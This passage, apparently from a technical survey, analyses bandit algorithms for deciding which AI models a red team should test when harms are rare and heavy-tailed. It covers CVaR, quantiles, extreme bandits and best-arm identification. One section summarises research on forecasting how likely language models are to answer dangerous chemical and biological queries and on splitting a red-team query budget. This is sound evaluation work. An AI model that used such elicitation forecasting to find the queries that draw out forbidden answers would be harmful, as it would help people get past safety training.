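The proof compares a model that causes a harm of 1 with probability $\tau$ and one that causes it with probability $\tau-\varepsilon$. Their CVaR scores differ by $\varepsilon/\tau$, which is large when $\tau$ is small, but the KL divergence between the models is only about $\varepsilon^2/\tau$. The team therefore needs on the order of $1/(\tau\Delta^2)$ tests to distinguish two models whose CVaR differs by $\Delta$, compared with $1/\Delta^2$ for the same gap in the mean of a score with ordinary variance. CVaR takes more tests because it depends only on the worst fraction $\tau$ of cases, which is one test in 200 when $\tau$ is 0.5%.

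At $\tau = 0.005$, the square root in the bound is about 14 times larger than at $\tau = 1$. Wang and colleagues also give a UCB rule whose regret matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. The rule takes its margin from Bernstein's inequality, which uses the small variance of rare events, and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution between 0 and 1.

With three models and 10,000 episodes, the lower bound is about 31. The first term of the rule's guarantee is more than 100,000, although regret can't exceed 10,000 when every gap is at most 1. So the result describes how the difficulty grows as $\tau$ shrinks, but a red team can't use it to predict how well the rule would do with the team's budget.

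### Exponential and logarithmic scores

*Entropic risk* weights large harms exponentially:

$$\rho_\lambda(X) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big], \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

*EVaR* (entropic value-at-risk) adds $\ln(1/\tau)/\lambda$ to the entropic risk and takes the smallest result over all $\lambda$. If harm is heavy-tailed, the expectation is infinite for every $\lambda$, so both scores are infinite, even for a Pareto with $\alpha = 5$, whose mean and variance are finite. Cassel and colleagues' guarantee for entropic risk requires the exponential itself to be sub-Gaussian. These scores are useful only for bounded or very light-tailed harm.

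The mean of log harm goes to the other extreme. Most episodes have harm 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the natural version is the mean of $\ln(1+X)$, which is finite for every Pareto severity. In the running example it is 0.0148 for B, 0.0139 for C and 0.0018 for A, so B scores as the most harmful, slightly ahead of C.

The logarithm of harm has an exponential tail, so its average is a much more reliable estimate than the average of the raw harm. An unseen harm could still have an arbitrarily large logarithm, so the team needs some bound on the tail, and a rough lower limit on the tail index is enough.

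Under this score, one harm of size 1,000,000 counts the same as about 20 harms of size 1. To use the ranking, a team would have to accept that weighting, and few would if the harms were measured in deaths or dollars.

### Harms beyond the quantile

A quantile doesn't measure how bad the harms beyond it are. Model A's quantiles exceed B's only at harms above 100,000, which each model reaches about 3 times in 10 million episodes. A team using the 99.5% quantile to find the safest model would choose A, because A's quantile is lower than B's and C's. Using a quantile high enough to rank A as the worst would take at least 29 million tests of each other model.

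*Diversification*, or spreading exposure over several independent risks, can also make the quantile worse. Suppose two independent systems each cause a harm of 1,000 on 0.4% of days. Each has a 99.5% quantile of 0. A company that sends half its work to each system, and so halves the harm each one can do, suffers some harm on about 0.8% of days. Its 99.5% quantile is 500, so it scores worse than a company that uses only one of the systems.

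CVaR gives the more intuitive answer here. The average harm over the worst 0.5% of days falls from 800 with one system to about 502 with both. CVaR is a *coherent* risk measure, so the score for a combination of risks is never higher than the sum of the separate scores. This is a good reason for a developer to prefer CVaR when dividing work among several models with bounded harm.

When harm has an infinite mean, though, no finite score can have this property. Suppose a coherent score depends only on the distribution, never falls when harm increases, and doubles when all harms double. Then the average of many independent harms from the same distribution can't score higher than a single harm. But as the number of harms grows, the probability that their average exceeds any given level $c$ approaches 1. If a harm that is almost certain to be at least $c$ scores close to $c$ or more, then the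 single harm must score at least $c$. This holds for every $c$, so its score is infinite.

For such harms, the quantile penalizes spreading exposure, which may even be right, because the average of independent Pareto harms with $\alpha \le 1$ is more likely than a single one to exceed any high threshold. A red team choosing which model to test isn't combining exposures, so this part of the objection matters more for deployment than for testing.

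The objection still holds for harms beyond the quantile. The team can estimate the 99.5% quantile within its budget because it depends on harms the team will see, and A's most serious harms aren't among them. A team that cares about harms above 100,000 can't learn about them by changing the score. It needs information from outside the tests, such as a severity model, and it should report the quantile as a measure of fairly common harm.

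### Risk over the whole stream of episodes

So far, each arm has had its own score, and regret has been the sum of the gaps from the best score. A team could instead score all its test results together. Cassel and colleagues combine all $T$ outcomes into one distribution, apply the risk measure to it and compare the result with the best a fully informed policy could achieve. When the risk measure is the mean, the difference is ordinary regret divided by $T$. For other measures, the two definitions can differ, because the score of a mixture of arms need not be the average of their scores.

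Cassel and colleagues show that with only two episodes, for instance, the best policy for CVaR may switch arms, because the outcome of the first episode affects which arm is best for the second. They also prove that a single arm is enough over a long run if the measure is *quasiconvex*, meaning that no mixture scores higher than the best of its parts.

Quantiles always pass this test. The probability that a mixture exceeds a given level is the weighted average of the arms' probabilities of exceeding it. The mixture's quantile therefore lies between the lowest and highest of the arms' quantiles, so mixing can't help in either search.

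A single arm is enough when the team wants the lowest CVaR of harm, which is the case Cassel and colleagues treat, but not always when it wants the highest. Suppose one model causes a harm of 100 in 0.5% of episodes and none in the rest, while another causes a harm of 50 every time. Each has an average harm of 50 over its worst 1% of episodes. If the team splits its tests equally, 0.25% of all episodes have a harm of 100 and the rest of the worst 1% have a harm of 50, for an average of 62.5. The average rises because the second model's harms of 50 fill places in the worst 1% that would be 0 if the team tested only the first.

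*Risk-sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) studies measures for which mixing arms helps even with 0-or-1 scores. Its main example is the *Gini deviation*, a measure of spread that equals $m(1-m)$ when a share $m of the scores are 1, and is highest at $m = 0.5$. In one experiment, the arms have rates of 0.4 and 0.9, which give Gini deviations of 0.24 and 0.09. Giving the first arm 80% of the tests and the second 20% brings the overall rate to 0.5 and the Gini deviation to 0.25. Mixing would not help with A, B and C, because their harm rates are so low that the Gini deviation rises with $m$ throughout their range, which makes C alone the best choice.

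When a mixture is optimal, the logic of the Lai–Robbins bound no longer applies, because testing the second arm is part of the best policy rather than a loss accepted in order to learn. Every arm in the mixture needs a fixed share of all tests, so $\ln T$ tests of an arm are far too few.

Tatlı and colleagues' UCB rule first tests every arm a set number of times. It then keeps a confidence region around each arm's whole distribution, finds the mixture with the highest plausible score and tests the arm furthest below its share in that mixture. If several mixtures look equally good, the rule must stay with one, because alternating between them can produce a blend worse than either. They prove that the shortfall per episode shrinks like a power of $\ln T/T$, with an exponent that depends on the measure. The proof assumes sub-Gaussian scores, so it doesn't cover heavy-tailed harm.

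A team may also care about the risk in its own regret. *Instantiating Bayesian CVaR lower bounds in Interactive Decision Making Problems*, by Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund (2026), applies CVaR to regret, averaging it over the worst share of outcomes when the problem is also drawn at random. With two arms whose scores are normal with variance 1, for every policy there is some way of drawing the problem that makes this average at least a constant times $\sqrt{T}$. At $T = 10{,}000$, the bound is about 7 for the plain average and 19 for the worst 1%. The constant never exceeds 0.2, however small the share of outcomes, so the bound is a weak guide to the rare, very bad runs that Fan and Glynn describe.

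## Searching for the largest single harm

A team can also score its whole series of tests by the largest harm it finds. One dramatic failure may be enough to delay a release, and finding smaller harms then adds little. In the bandit literature, this problem is called the *extreme bandit* or *max K-armed bandit*. Cicirello and Smith introduced it in 2005 for choosing among search heuristics, where only the best solution found counts. Carpentier and Valko's *Extreme bandits* (2014) was motivated by network security, where an analyst wants to catch the one machine that sends out an extreme burst of connections.

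Let $X_{a,t}$ be the harm that arm $a$ would return in episode $t$. The *extreme regret* compares the policy's expected maximum with that of the best single arm:

$$R^{\max}_T = \max_a \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\le T} X_{a,t}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\le T} X_t\Big].$$

### Why the cost of a wasted test is no longer fixed

A UCB rule for means can settle on the wrong arm when the goal is to find the largest single harm. Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017), in *Max K-armed bandit*, simulate three Pareto arms over 100,000 tests. One arm has the highest mean, 3.7, but a light tail (index 15), so its expected maximum is 7.7. Another has a mean of 3 but a much heavier tail (index 1.5), so its expected maximum is about 5,800. As a rule based on means estimates them more accurately, it becomes more likely to choose the first arm.

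The same thing happens to a team that runs KL-UCB on the harm rates of Models A, B and C. KL-UCB gives most of the tests to C, whose harms never exceed 1. With its split of 400, 1,250 and 8,350 tests, the median of the largest harm found is about 27. The median is about 95 with an equal split and about 250 when the team tests only B.

The Lai–Robbins lower bound on the number of tests of a weaker arm becomes a bound on regret only because each of those tests adds the same expected regret, which is the gap between that arm's mean and the best arm's mean. In a search for the largest single harm, the loss varies from test to test, because testing the wrong model matters only if the same test on the right model would have found the largest harm of the whole search.

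A policy that spends $n$ of its $T$ tests on other arms, with $n$ fixed in advance, loses at most the difference between the best arm's expected maximum over $T$ tests and over $T-n$ tests. For a Pareto arm with $\alpha > 1$, the expected maximum grows like $T^{1/\alpha}$, so this difference is about $n/(\alpha T)$ of the maximum. In the simulation by Achab and colleagues, spending 1,000 of the 100,000 tests on other arms would lower the expected maximum of 5,800 by about 40, and spending $\ln T$ tests, or about 12, would lower it by less than 1. A policy can therefore run many more than $\ln T$ tests on the wrong arms and still have an extreme regret that tends to zero.

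The test-counting part of the Lai–Robbins proof still works if "best" means having the heaviest tail. But $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ is zero again unless the team makes an assumption about the tails' shape, because moving an arbitrarily small amount of probability can give any arm the heaviest tail. Counting tests is still useful for upper bounds. *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025) uses the number of tests of suboptimal arms to bound the extreme regret of its rule, MaxUCB.

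### The best model depends on the budget

The maximum of $T$ harms is at least the first harm and at most their sum, so its expectation is finite exactly when the mean harm is finite. For A and B, both expected maxima are infinite even for a single test, so extreme regret is undefined, as ordinary regret was.

Quantiles of the maximum avoid this problem. When harms are rare, the largest of $n$ harms stays below $x$ with probability about $\exp(-nq\,x^{-\alpha})$, so its median is

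$$\left(\frac{qn}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

| Tests of one model | Median largest harm, Model A | Median largest harm, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45 | 251 |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| 1 million | 33,000 | 42,000 |
| 10 million | 870,000 | 540,000 |

These medians are somewhat higher than the levels that each model exceeds once on average in 10,000 tests, which are 27 for A and 167 for B. As the number of tests grows, A's median overtakes B's after about 2.2 million tests, and A's level overtakes B's after about 3.2 million, when both levels are 100,000.

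With 10,000 tests of each model, there is about a 21% chance that A produces the larger maximum, so a team that wants to find the worst failure it can within that budget should test B. Over billions of uses, however, A will do the greatest single harm. A policy designed to find the heaviest tail is useful for identifying the model that will do the most harm at that scale, but it is the wrong policy for a team that only wants the largest failure its own tests can find.

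*No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2015) shows that the best arm can depend on the budget in this way, and that sometimes no single arm is best. In one of its examples, restated in terms of harm, one model always causes a harm of 0.5, and another causes a harm of 1 with probability 1/4 and no harm otherwise. With two tests, the expected maximum harm is 0.5 if both go to the first model and about 0.44 if both go to the second. Testing each model once raises it to 0.625.

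The choice of which arm to test next can also depend on the results so far. Nishihara and colleagues describe a "greedy oracle", which is given the distributions and always tests the arm with the largest expected improvement on the current record. If harm is capped at one million, this oracle tests B until the record passes about 3,500 and then switches to A, because A is more likely to produce the very large harms that could still beat the record. It has about a 6% chance of switching within 10,000 tests.

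### No policy beats an equal split on every problem

Nishihara and colleagues measure a policy by how many times as many tests it needs to match the expected result of using only the best arm. An equal split among $K$ arms needs $K$ times as many, since it gives each arm one test in $K$. They also prove that every policy needs about $K$ times as many tests on some set of $K$ distributions, at infinitely many budgets. With three models, a team could need about 30,000 tests to do as well as 10,000 on the right one.

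Their proof uses a sequence of harm levels, each closer to the maximum and far rarer than the one before, and assigns each level to one arm at random. The best arm at one budget may therefore be useless at the next. Earlier results give no information about which arm has the next level, so the policy has to try every arm.

This theorem concerns scores between 0 and 1. It compares numbers of tests because differences in the maximum can be misleading when scores are bounded. If the best arm can get arbitrarily close to the bound, any policy that keeps testing every arm eventually gets close too, so its extreme regret tends to zero even if it learns nothing from the results.

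The theorem allows good performance on particular problems, but it means that a policy needs some assumption linking the observed harms to larger ones not yet observed. The usual assumption, from extreme-value theory, is that the tail has a regular shape.

### Weak and strong guarantees

Algorithms for extreme bandits have two kinds of guarantee. Regret *vanishes in the weak sense* if it becomes negligible relative to the best arm's expected maximum, and *in the strong sense* if it tends to zero.

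With three arms, an equal split gives the best arm $T/3$ tests. If that arm is Pareto with $\alpha = 1.5$ and the others have much lighter tails, the team gets about 48% of the best expected maximum at any large $T$, so regret doesn't vanish in either the weak or the strong sense. If the best arm has an exponential tail, its expected maximum grows like $\ln T$, so a third of the tests gives nearly the same value. Regret then vanishes in the weak sense, although the difference stays near a positive constant. Meeting the weak guarantee is therefore good evidence that a policy allocates tests well when tails follow a power law, but little evidence when they are exponential.

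### ExtremeHunter

Carpentier and Valko assume that each arm's tail is close to a Pareto tail:

$$\big|P(X>x)-Cx^{-\alpha}\big|\le C'x^{-\alpha(1+\beta)}.$$

The constant $C$ corresponds to the harm rate $q$ of Models A and B. A larger $\beta$ means that the tail approaches the power law faster. If $\alpha > 1$, the expected maximum of $n$ tests is approximately

$$(Cn)^{1/\alpha}\,\Gamma\!\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\right),$$

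where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers.

The ExtremeHunter policy tests every arm a set number of times, estimates $\alpha$ and $C$ for each, and puts the most optimistic plausible values into this formula. It then tests the arm with the highest result and updates the estimates. This applies the UCB principle to the expected maximum instead of the mean.

The team must supply a lower limit $b$ on every arm's $\beta$. Carpentier and Valko cite a result showing that no procedure can reliably learn $\beta$ from data. The limit determines how far the policy may rely on extrapolation from ordinary harms to extreme ones, so it is the same kind of input as the moment bound in robust UCB.

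Carpentier and Valko prove that regret vanishes in the weak sense. Achab and colleagues sharpen the analysis and prove that it vanishes in the strong sense when $b \ge 1$. They also show that a simpler policy, ExtremeETC ("explore then commit"), has the same guarantee. It tests all arms equally, then picks the one with the highest index and stays with it. In their simulation, the equal testing took about 7,000 of the 100,000 tests.

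The problem also reduces to an ordinary bandit if every harm below a high threshold is counted as 0. When the threshold is high enough, the arm with the heaviest tail also has the highest mean, and robust UCB finds it while wasting on the order of $\ln T$ tests. But how high the threshold must be depends on the difference between the two smallest tail indices, which the team doesn't know.

For A and B, the gamma function in ExtremeHunter's index has no finite positive value, so ExtremeHunter treats both indices as infinite and can't tell the two models apart. One could replace the expected maximum with the median of the maximum, $(Cn/\ln 2)^{1/\alpha}$, which is finite for every $\alpha$, but the proofs don't cover that version.

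### Max-Median

*Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021) proposes Max-Median, a policy that avoids estimating the tail. Suppose the least-tested model has had $m$ tests. The index of a model with $N$ tests is its $\lceil N/m\rceil$-th largest harm, which approximates the median of the largest harm in a group of $m$ tests. For example, if B has had 6,000 tests and the least-tested model 2,000, B's index is its third-largest harm. Using the same $m$ for every model makes them comparable despite their unequal numbers of tests.

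The policy usually tests the model with the highest index, but with a small probability that shrinks over time, it picks a model at random. Bhatt and colleagues assume finite means and prove strong guarantees for exponential tails and weak ones for power-law tails. The power-law guarantee becomes strong if the best arm's $\beta$ exceeds $1/\alpha$.

Later work casts doubt on the policy. Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, ran it on five Pareto arms with tail indices from 1.1 to 2.3. In at least a quarter of the runs, it tested the best arm fewer than 35 times in 50,000 tests. They used random exploration with probability $1/(t+1)$, which amounts to only about nine tests over a run, so an arm with an unlucky start is rarely tested again. They also found a possible mistake in the proof, and after correcting it, they could not see how to show that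 a sum is finite, as the proof requires.

### Quantiles of maxima

Comparing the largest harm from each of two models is unreliable even after many tests. Baudry and colleagues show that, for power-law tails, the probability of choosing the wrong model this way falls only as a power of the number of tests. Their remedy, the *quantile of maxima* (QoMax), resembles the median of means. The red team splits a model's tests into $b$ batches of $n$, takes the largest harm in each batch, and then takes a quantile of those maxima, such as the median.

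They assume that one arm's tail *dominates* the others, meaning that for some constant $c > 1$, the best arm is more than $c$ times as likely as any other to exceed each harm level beyond some threshold. If the batches are large enough, the chance that QoMax favours the wrong arm falls exponentially as the number of batches grows. For two Pareto arms with tail indices 1.5 and 2, batches of three are enough.

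QoMax-ETC tests every arm equally, computes each arm's QoMax and commits to the arm with the highest value. Its regret vanishes in the strong sense if one tail dominates, the best arm's expected maximum grows regularly and slowly enough, and the batches grow in size and number. QoMax-SDA chooses which arms to test in each round. The most-tested arm is the leader, and the others challenge it. Each comparison uses all of the challenger's data and an equal amount of the leader's, so a long record gives the leader no advantage. The algorithm then tests the challengers that win and any that have had very few tests. If there are none, it tests the leader. QoMax-SDA's regret vanishes in the strong sense for exponential tails and in the weak sense for power laws with finite means.

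In the five-arm experiment, QoMax-SDA with the median tested the best arm at least 20,000 times out of 50,000 in 99% of runs. Both QoMax policies did better than ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC, even though those were designed for Pareto tails. ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC did better than both QoMax policies in a harder experiment, where the Pareto assumption helped them.

QoMax can also be used when the mean is infinite, because it depends only on the order of the harms. Replacing each harm $X$ by $\ln(1+X)$ leaves its choices unchanged but turns the power-law tails of A and B into exponential ones with finite expected maxima. The strong guarantee for QoMax-SDA then applies to the largest log harm, so it covers a team's search for the heaviest tail even when $\alpha$ is below 1, as long as the team measures its shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

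The guarantee doesn't help with 10,000 tests. Baudry and colleagues recommend about $(\ln T)^2$ batches of $\ln T$ tests for QoMax-ETC, which here means about 85 batches of nine. For each of the three models, most batches contain no harm, so every median is 0. With the 90% quantile, C would usually score 1 and the others 0, because only C does harm in more than a tenth of its batches. The team would then commit to C, the only model that can't produce a harm above 1.

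Each batch needs more than 2.2 million tests for the median of the batch maxima to rank A above B. If a batch has $\ln T$ tests, $T$ must have about 950,000 digits. A higher quantile allows smaller batches but requires more of them, and the total number of tests remains in the millions.

Assuming an exact Pareto law makes the problem much easier because the team can estimate each tail index from all the harms, including small ones. A's estimated tail would be heavier than B's in roughly 75% of runs after 10,000 tests of each model, and in 95% after about 50,000. But nearly all of those harms are far below 100,000, the level at which A becomes the more dangerous model, so the conclusion depends on the power law continuing beyond the data.

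### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models allow a different kind of extrapolation, because a tester can measure how close a harmless episode came to being harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's answer shows a chosen behaviour. A model that refuses a request almost every time may still have a small chance of complying. Testers can compute the probability of one specific answer from the model's output probabilities, or estimate the chance of any useful answer by sampling repeatedly.

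Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They assume that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is linear in that score. The Gumbel distribution, one of the three limiting distributions for maxima in extreme-value theory, has a tail of this shape. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

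Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. The line implies that it falls to two thirds of its value again with each further tenfold increase in queries, so one query in 10,000 should exceed about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%.

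In tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fits a log-normal distribution to $-\ln p$ for all the queries.

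Jones and colleagues then used the forecasts to divide a red-team budget between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model wrote queries to find the one with the highest elicitation probability, and Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. Using 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, the researchers forecast which model would find the better query with the rest of the budget. They were right in 63% of 223 settings, while always making the more common choice would have been right in 54%. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

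This is an extreme bandit with two arms and one decision, much like ExtremeETC. The improvement over the simple baseline is modest, and many of the wrong choices made little difference because the two results were close. The arms are query generators, whereas A, B and C are models under attack. A team could give the same queries to several target models and forecast each one's highest elicitation probability, but Jones and colleagues didn't test this. Such a forecast would show which model is most likely to give a forbidden answer to its worst query, but not how much damage the answer would do, which is the difference between A and B.

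The method's advantage is that every query contributes a number, even if no harmful answer appears. By contrast, about 9,990 of 10,000 ordinary tests of Model A return 0. But the method requires repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers per query when they counted any useful answer as harmful. *Importance sampling*, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies to single queries, can reduce the number of answers needed.

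### When the forecast fails

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examine where these forecasts go wrong. When the line is fitted to ten points, random variation in the few highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. A tail that curves away from the line can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test set lacks a rare kind of input, the forecast is too low, because the line describes only the kinds of input that the testers saw.

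Researchers forecast the highest probability, among real user prompts marked as toxic, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. This is a practical version of the problem Nishihara and colleagues construct, in which the inputs seen so far contain no information about the next, rarer kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail becomes easier to forecast. They repeatedly use a small set of inputs to forecast the highest scores in a large set, then adjust the model to reduce the error. They block adjustments that would make an input riskier, since a model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. This reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a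 grid world with rare traps. A developer could do this before sending a model to a red team, but an outside team can't change the model's tail.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several other recent methods for estimating rare behaviours, including learned representations that isolate rare events. Most of this work estimates the risk of one model at a time. To use these methods to choose which model to test next, a team would also need an uncertainty margin for each forecast, which Jones and colleagues leave to future work.

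## Choosing a model when testing ends

Most evaluations end with a decision to release a snapshot, hold it back, or study it further. In best-arm identification, only this decision counts. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) give the example of a company that compares skin cream formulas and cares only about the one it ends up selling. They measure success by the *simple regret*, the gap between the best arm and the arm the team finally recommends.

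Best-arm identification comes in two forms. With *fixed confidence*, the team chooses an error probability $\delta$, such as 5%, and uses as few tests as possible to name the best arm with at most that chance of being wrong. With a *fixed budget*, the team has $T$ tests and wants the smallest chance of a wrong choice. A regulator that has to defend its ruling needs the fixed-confidence form, while outside testers with a few days of access have a fixed budget.

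Neither the fixed-budget nor the fixed-confidence form is always easier. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) shows that with two arms, a fixed budget may require fewer tests for the same reliability. With more arms, according to *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016), the fixed-budget problem appears to be significantly harder unless the team knows the problem's difficulty in advance. Difficulty is usually measured by $H$, the sum of $1/\Delta_a^2$ over the weaker arms.

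### The price of 95% confidence

The lower bound for fixed confidence again compares the real models with an invented set in which a different model is best. Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn (2019), in *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions*, start from the inequality

$$\sum_{a=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[N_a]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu'_a)\ \ge\ \mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta)\ \ge\ \ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta},$$

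which holds for every such invented set $\nu'$. The team needs about $\ln(1/\delta)$ units of evidence, where a consistent policy needs $\ln T$. At $\delta = 5\%$, $\mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta)$ is 2.65, compared with $\ln T = 9.2$ at 10,000 tests.

The invented set may also change the best arm. Suppose every harm counts as 1, so that C is the most harmful model with a rate of 2%. If C's true rate were 0.9%, B would be the most harmful, so the team has to rule that out by testing C. A regret-minimising policy gets this evidence for free, because it tests C most of the time anyway. Here a test of C costs as much as any other test, and the bound requires the team to find the cheapest mixture:

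$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total tests}]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta)}{\displaystyle\max_{w}\,\min_{\nu'}\,\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu'_a)},$$

where $w_a$ is the share of tests that go to arm $a$. Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn prove that the best shares are unique and that every arm's share is positive. Solving the problem for the three harm rates gives the first two rows below.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Total |
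|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful model, 95% confidence | 175 | 1,610 | 1,450 | about 3,240 |
| Safest model, 95% confidence | 710 | 495 | 95 | about 1,300 |
| KL-UCB for the most harmful model | 400 | 1,250 | 8,350 | 10,000 |

In the second row, the team would test A about 710 times, which would produce 0.7 harms on average. The team would then name A the safest model, even though it has the heaviest tail.

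### Why low regret gives a weaker final choice

The chance that $n$ tests of a model give a badly misleading average falls like $e^{-cn}$, for some constant $c$ that depends on the models. If a team splits $T$ tests equally among three models, $n$ is $T/3$, and the chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially in $T$. A regret-optimal policy gives a weak model only about $k\ln T$ tests, for some constant $k$, so $e^{-cn}$ becomes $T^{-ck}$, which falls only as a power of $T$.

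A cleverer rule for the final choice can't repair this. Suppose a policy keeps its regret below some multiple of $\varepsilon(T)$ on every problem with 0-or-1 scores. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz prove that for any three or more models with different rates, all below 1, there is a way of labelling the models for which

$$\text{expected simple regret}\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(T)},$$

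where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap and $D$ is a constant. The smaller the regret a policy guarantees, the larger this lower limit becomes. When $\varepsilon(T)$ is $\ln T$, as for UCB, the limit is a power of $T$. The theorem has to allow relabelling because a policy could favour the right model by luck.

The proof considers runs in which the best and worst models both score 0 in every test, so the data can't distinguish them. Such runs are more likely when the policy allocates fewer tests to these two models.

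At 10,000 tests the effect is small. If we fix the split in advance at KL-UCB's typical 400, 1,250 and 8,350 tests, B's observed harm rate is above C's in about 0.2% of runs, compared with about 0.03% for an equal split. Doubling the budget widens the difference in relative terms. KL-UCB then gives B only about 1,650 tests, and the chance of error falls to 0.03%, while for an equal split it falls below one in a million. These figures are rough because the real KL-UCB would test B again whenever B looked worse than C.

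Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz also find, in theory and in simulations, that UCB-type policies can beat an equal split when the budget is small or moderate. Li, Fan and Hong (2025) study problems with very many arms in *UCB for Large-Scale Pure Exploration*, and when testing ends they recommend the arm that was tested most. If the best arm's lead doesn't shrink as arms are added, a budget proportional to the number of arms keeps the chance of a correct choice from falling toward zero. Their result covers a broad class of UCB rules, but not UCB1, which spread its tests too evenly in their experiments. A developer with a thousand fine-tuned variants could use such a rule, but only if the variances have a common upper limit, which excludes models like A and B because their variance is infinite.

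### Elimination, halving and LUCB

*Successive elimination* and *LUCB* (lower and upper confidence bounds) are common rules for identification with fixed confidence. Successive elimination tests every remaining model once per round and stops when one is left. In a search for the most harmful model, it drops any model whose confidence interval lies entirely below another's (or above, if the search is for the least harmful). LUCB tests only the current leader and its strongest challenger in each round. In a search for the most harmful model, it stops when the leader's lower bound reaches the upper bound of every other model.

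For a fixed budget, *successive rejects* runs $K-1$ phases and, after each one, drops the model that ranks last on the team's chosen measure. With three models and 10,000 tests, the standard schedule gives each model 2,500 tests, drops one, and gives the remaining two about 1,250 more each. If the team is looking for the highest harm rate, it will almost always drop A first. B and C then have 3,750 tests each, and the chance of choosing B by mistake is about 0.015%, half the chance under an equal split. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* shows that, in general, the simple regret falls like $\exp(-cT/(H\ln K))$ for a numerical constant $c$.

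*Successive halving* drops half of the remaining models after each round. With eight models and three rounds of 3,200 tests each, every model gets 400 tests in the first round, the remaining four get 800 each in the second, and the last two get 1,600 each in the third. The method is useful when most candidates are easy to rule out.

### Stopping when harm is heavy-tailed

When scores have no ceiling, any model may have a rare, enormous harm that testing has missed. Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn prove that if the class of distributions allows such harms, a fixed-confidence search for the highest mean needs infinitely many tests, on average, of every model except the best one. As with regret, this can happen even if every tail is light.

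A policy searching for the safest model can keep regret logarithmic without knowing the tail, but the team loses this advantage when it must stop testing and guarantee its choice. Suppose the safest model has a mean harm of 0.02 and the next has 0.05. If the first model also did a harm of one billion once in 10 billion episodes, its mean would rise by 0.1, and it would no longer be the safest. The fixed-confidence inequality requires enough tests of that model to rule this out. Because the hidden harm could be arbitrarily rare and correspondingly large, the expected number of tests is infinite. A regret-minimising policy avoids this only because it never stops testing the model it prefers.

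Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn restore a finite bound by assuming a known limit on a moment, such as the mean of the squared harm. Their algorithm repeatedly uses the data so far to compute the best split of tests among the models, tests in those proportions, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. As $\delta$ goes to 0, its expected number of tests matches the lower bound to leading order. The bound can still require far more tests than a red team can run. With harm capped at one million, B has a higher mean than A, and showing this with 95% confidence takes at least 80 million tests of A.

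Choosing a model is easier with a fixed budget, because the team only needs to be right about the models it actually has. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, search for the arm with the lowest mean, the lowest CVaR or the lowest weighted sum of the two. They assume that every arm has a finite moment of some order above 1, but that the team knows neither the order nor the size. With two arms, if a policy's error probability tends to 0 on every problem of this kind, it can't fall exponentially as the budget grows when the safest arm has a power-law tail. The safest model can then produce a run of harms that looks like data from a much more harmful model, and the probability of such a run falls too slowly. If the safest model's harm has a ceiling, as C's does, it can't produce such a run.

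How fast the probability of choosing the wrong model falls depends on how each model's average harm is estimated. If the estimates are ordinary averages and the safest model's harm is Pareto with index $\alpha$, the error probability can fall as slowly as $T^{-(\alpha-1)}$ in the total number of tests $T$. At that rate, with $\alpha = 1.5$, cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many tests. Kagrecha and colleagues replace the averages in successive rejects with truncated means or medians of block averages, and let the truncation threshold or block length grow like $n^q$, where $n$ is the number of tests of a given model. The error probability then falls like $\exp(-\gamma T^{1-q})$, where the constant $\gamma$ depends on the problem. A smaller $q$ gives a faster rate, but the guarantee takes more tests to apply.

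In the paper's simulations with ten heavy-tailed arms, both robust versions clearly beat ordinary averages. With exponential harms, the medians did worse than the averages. The simulations also tested a truncated rule with slightly wrong inputs, including a limit of 0.05 on the second moment when the correct limit was 0.057 on the moment of order 1.9. This rule performed very poorly, but adding $T^{0.3}$ to its threshold made it perform almost as well as a rule with correct inputs.

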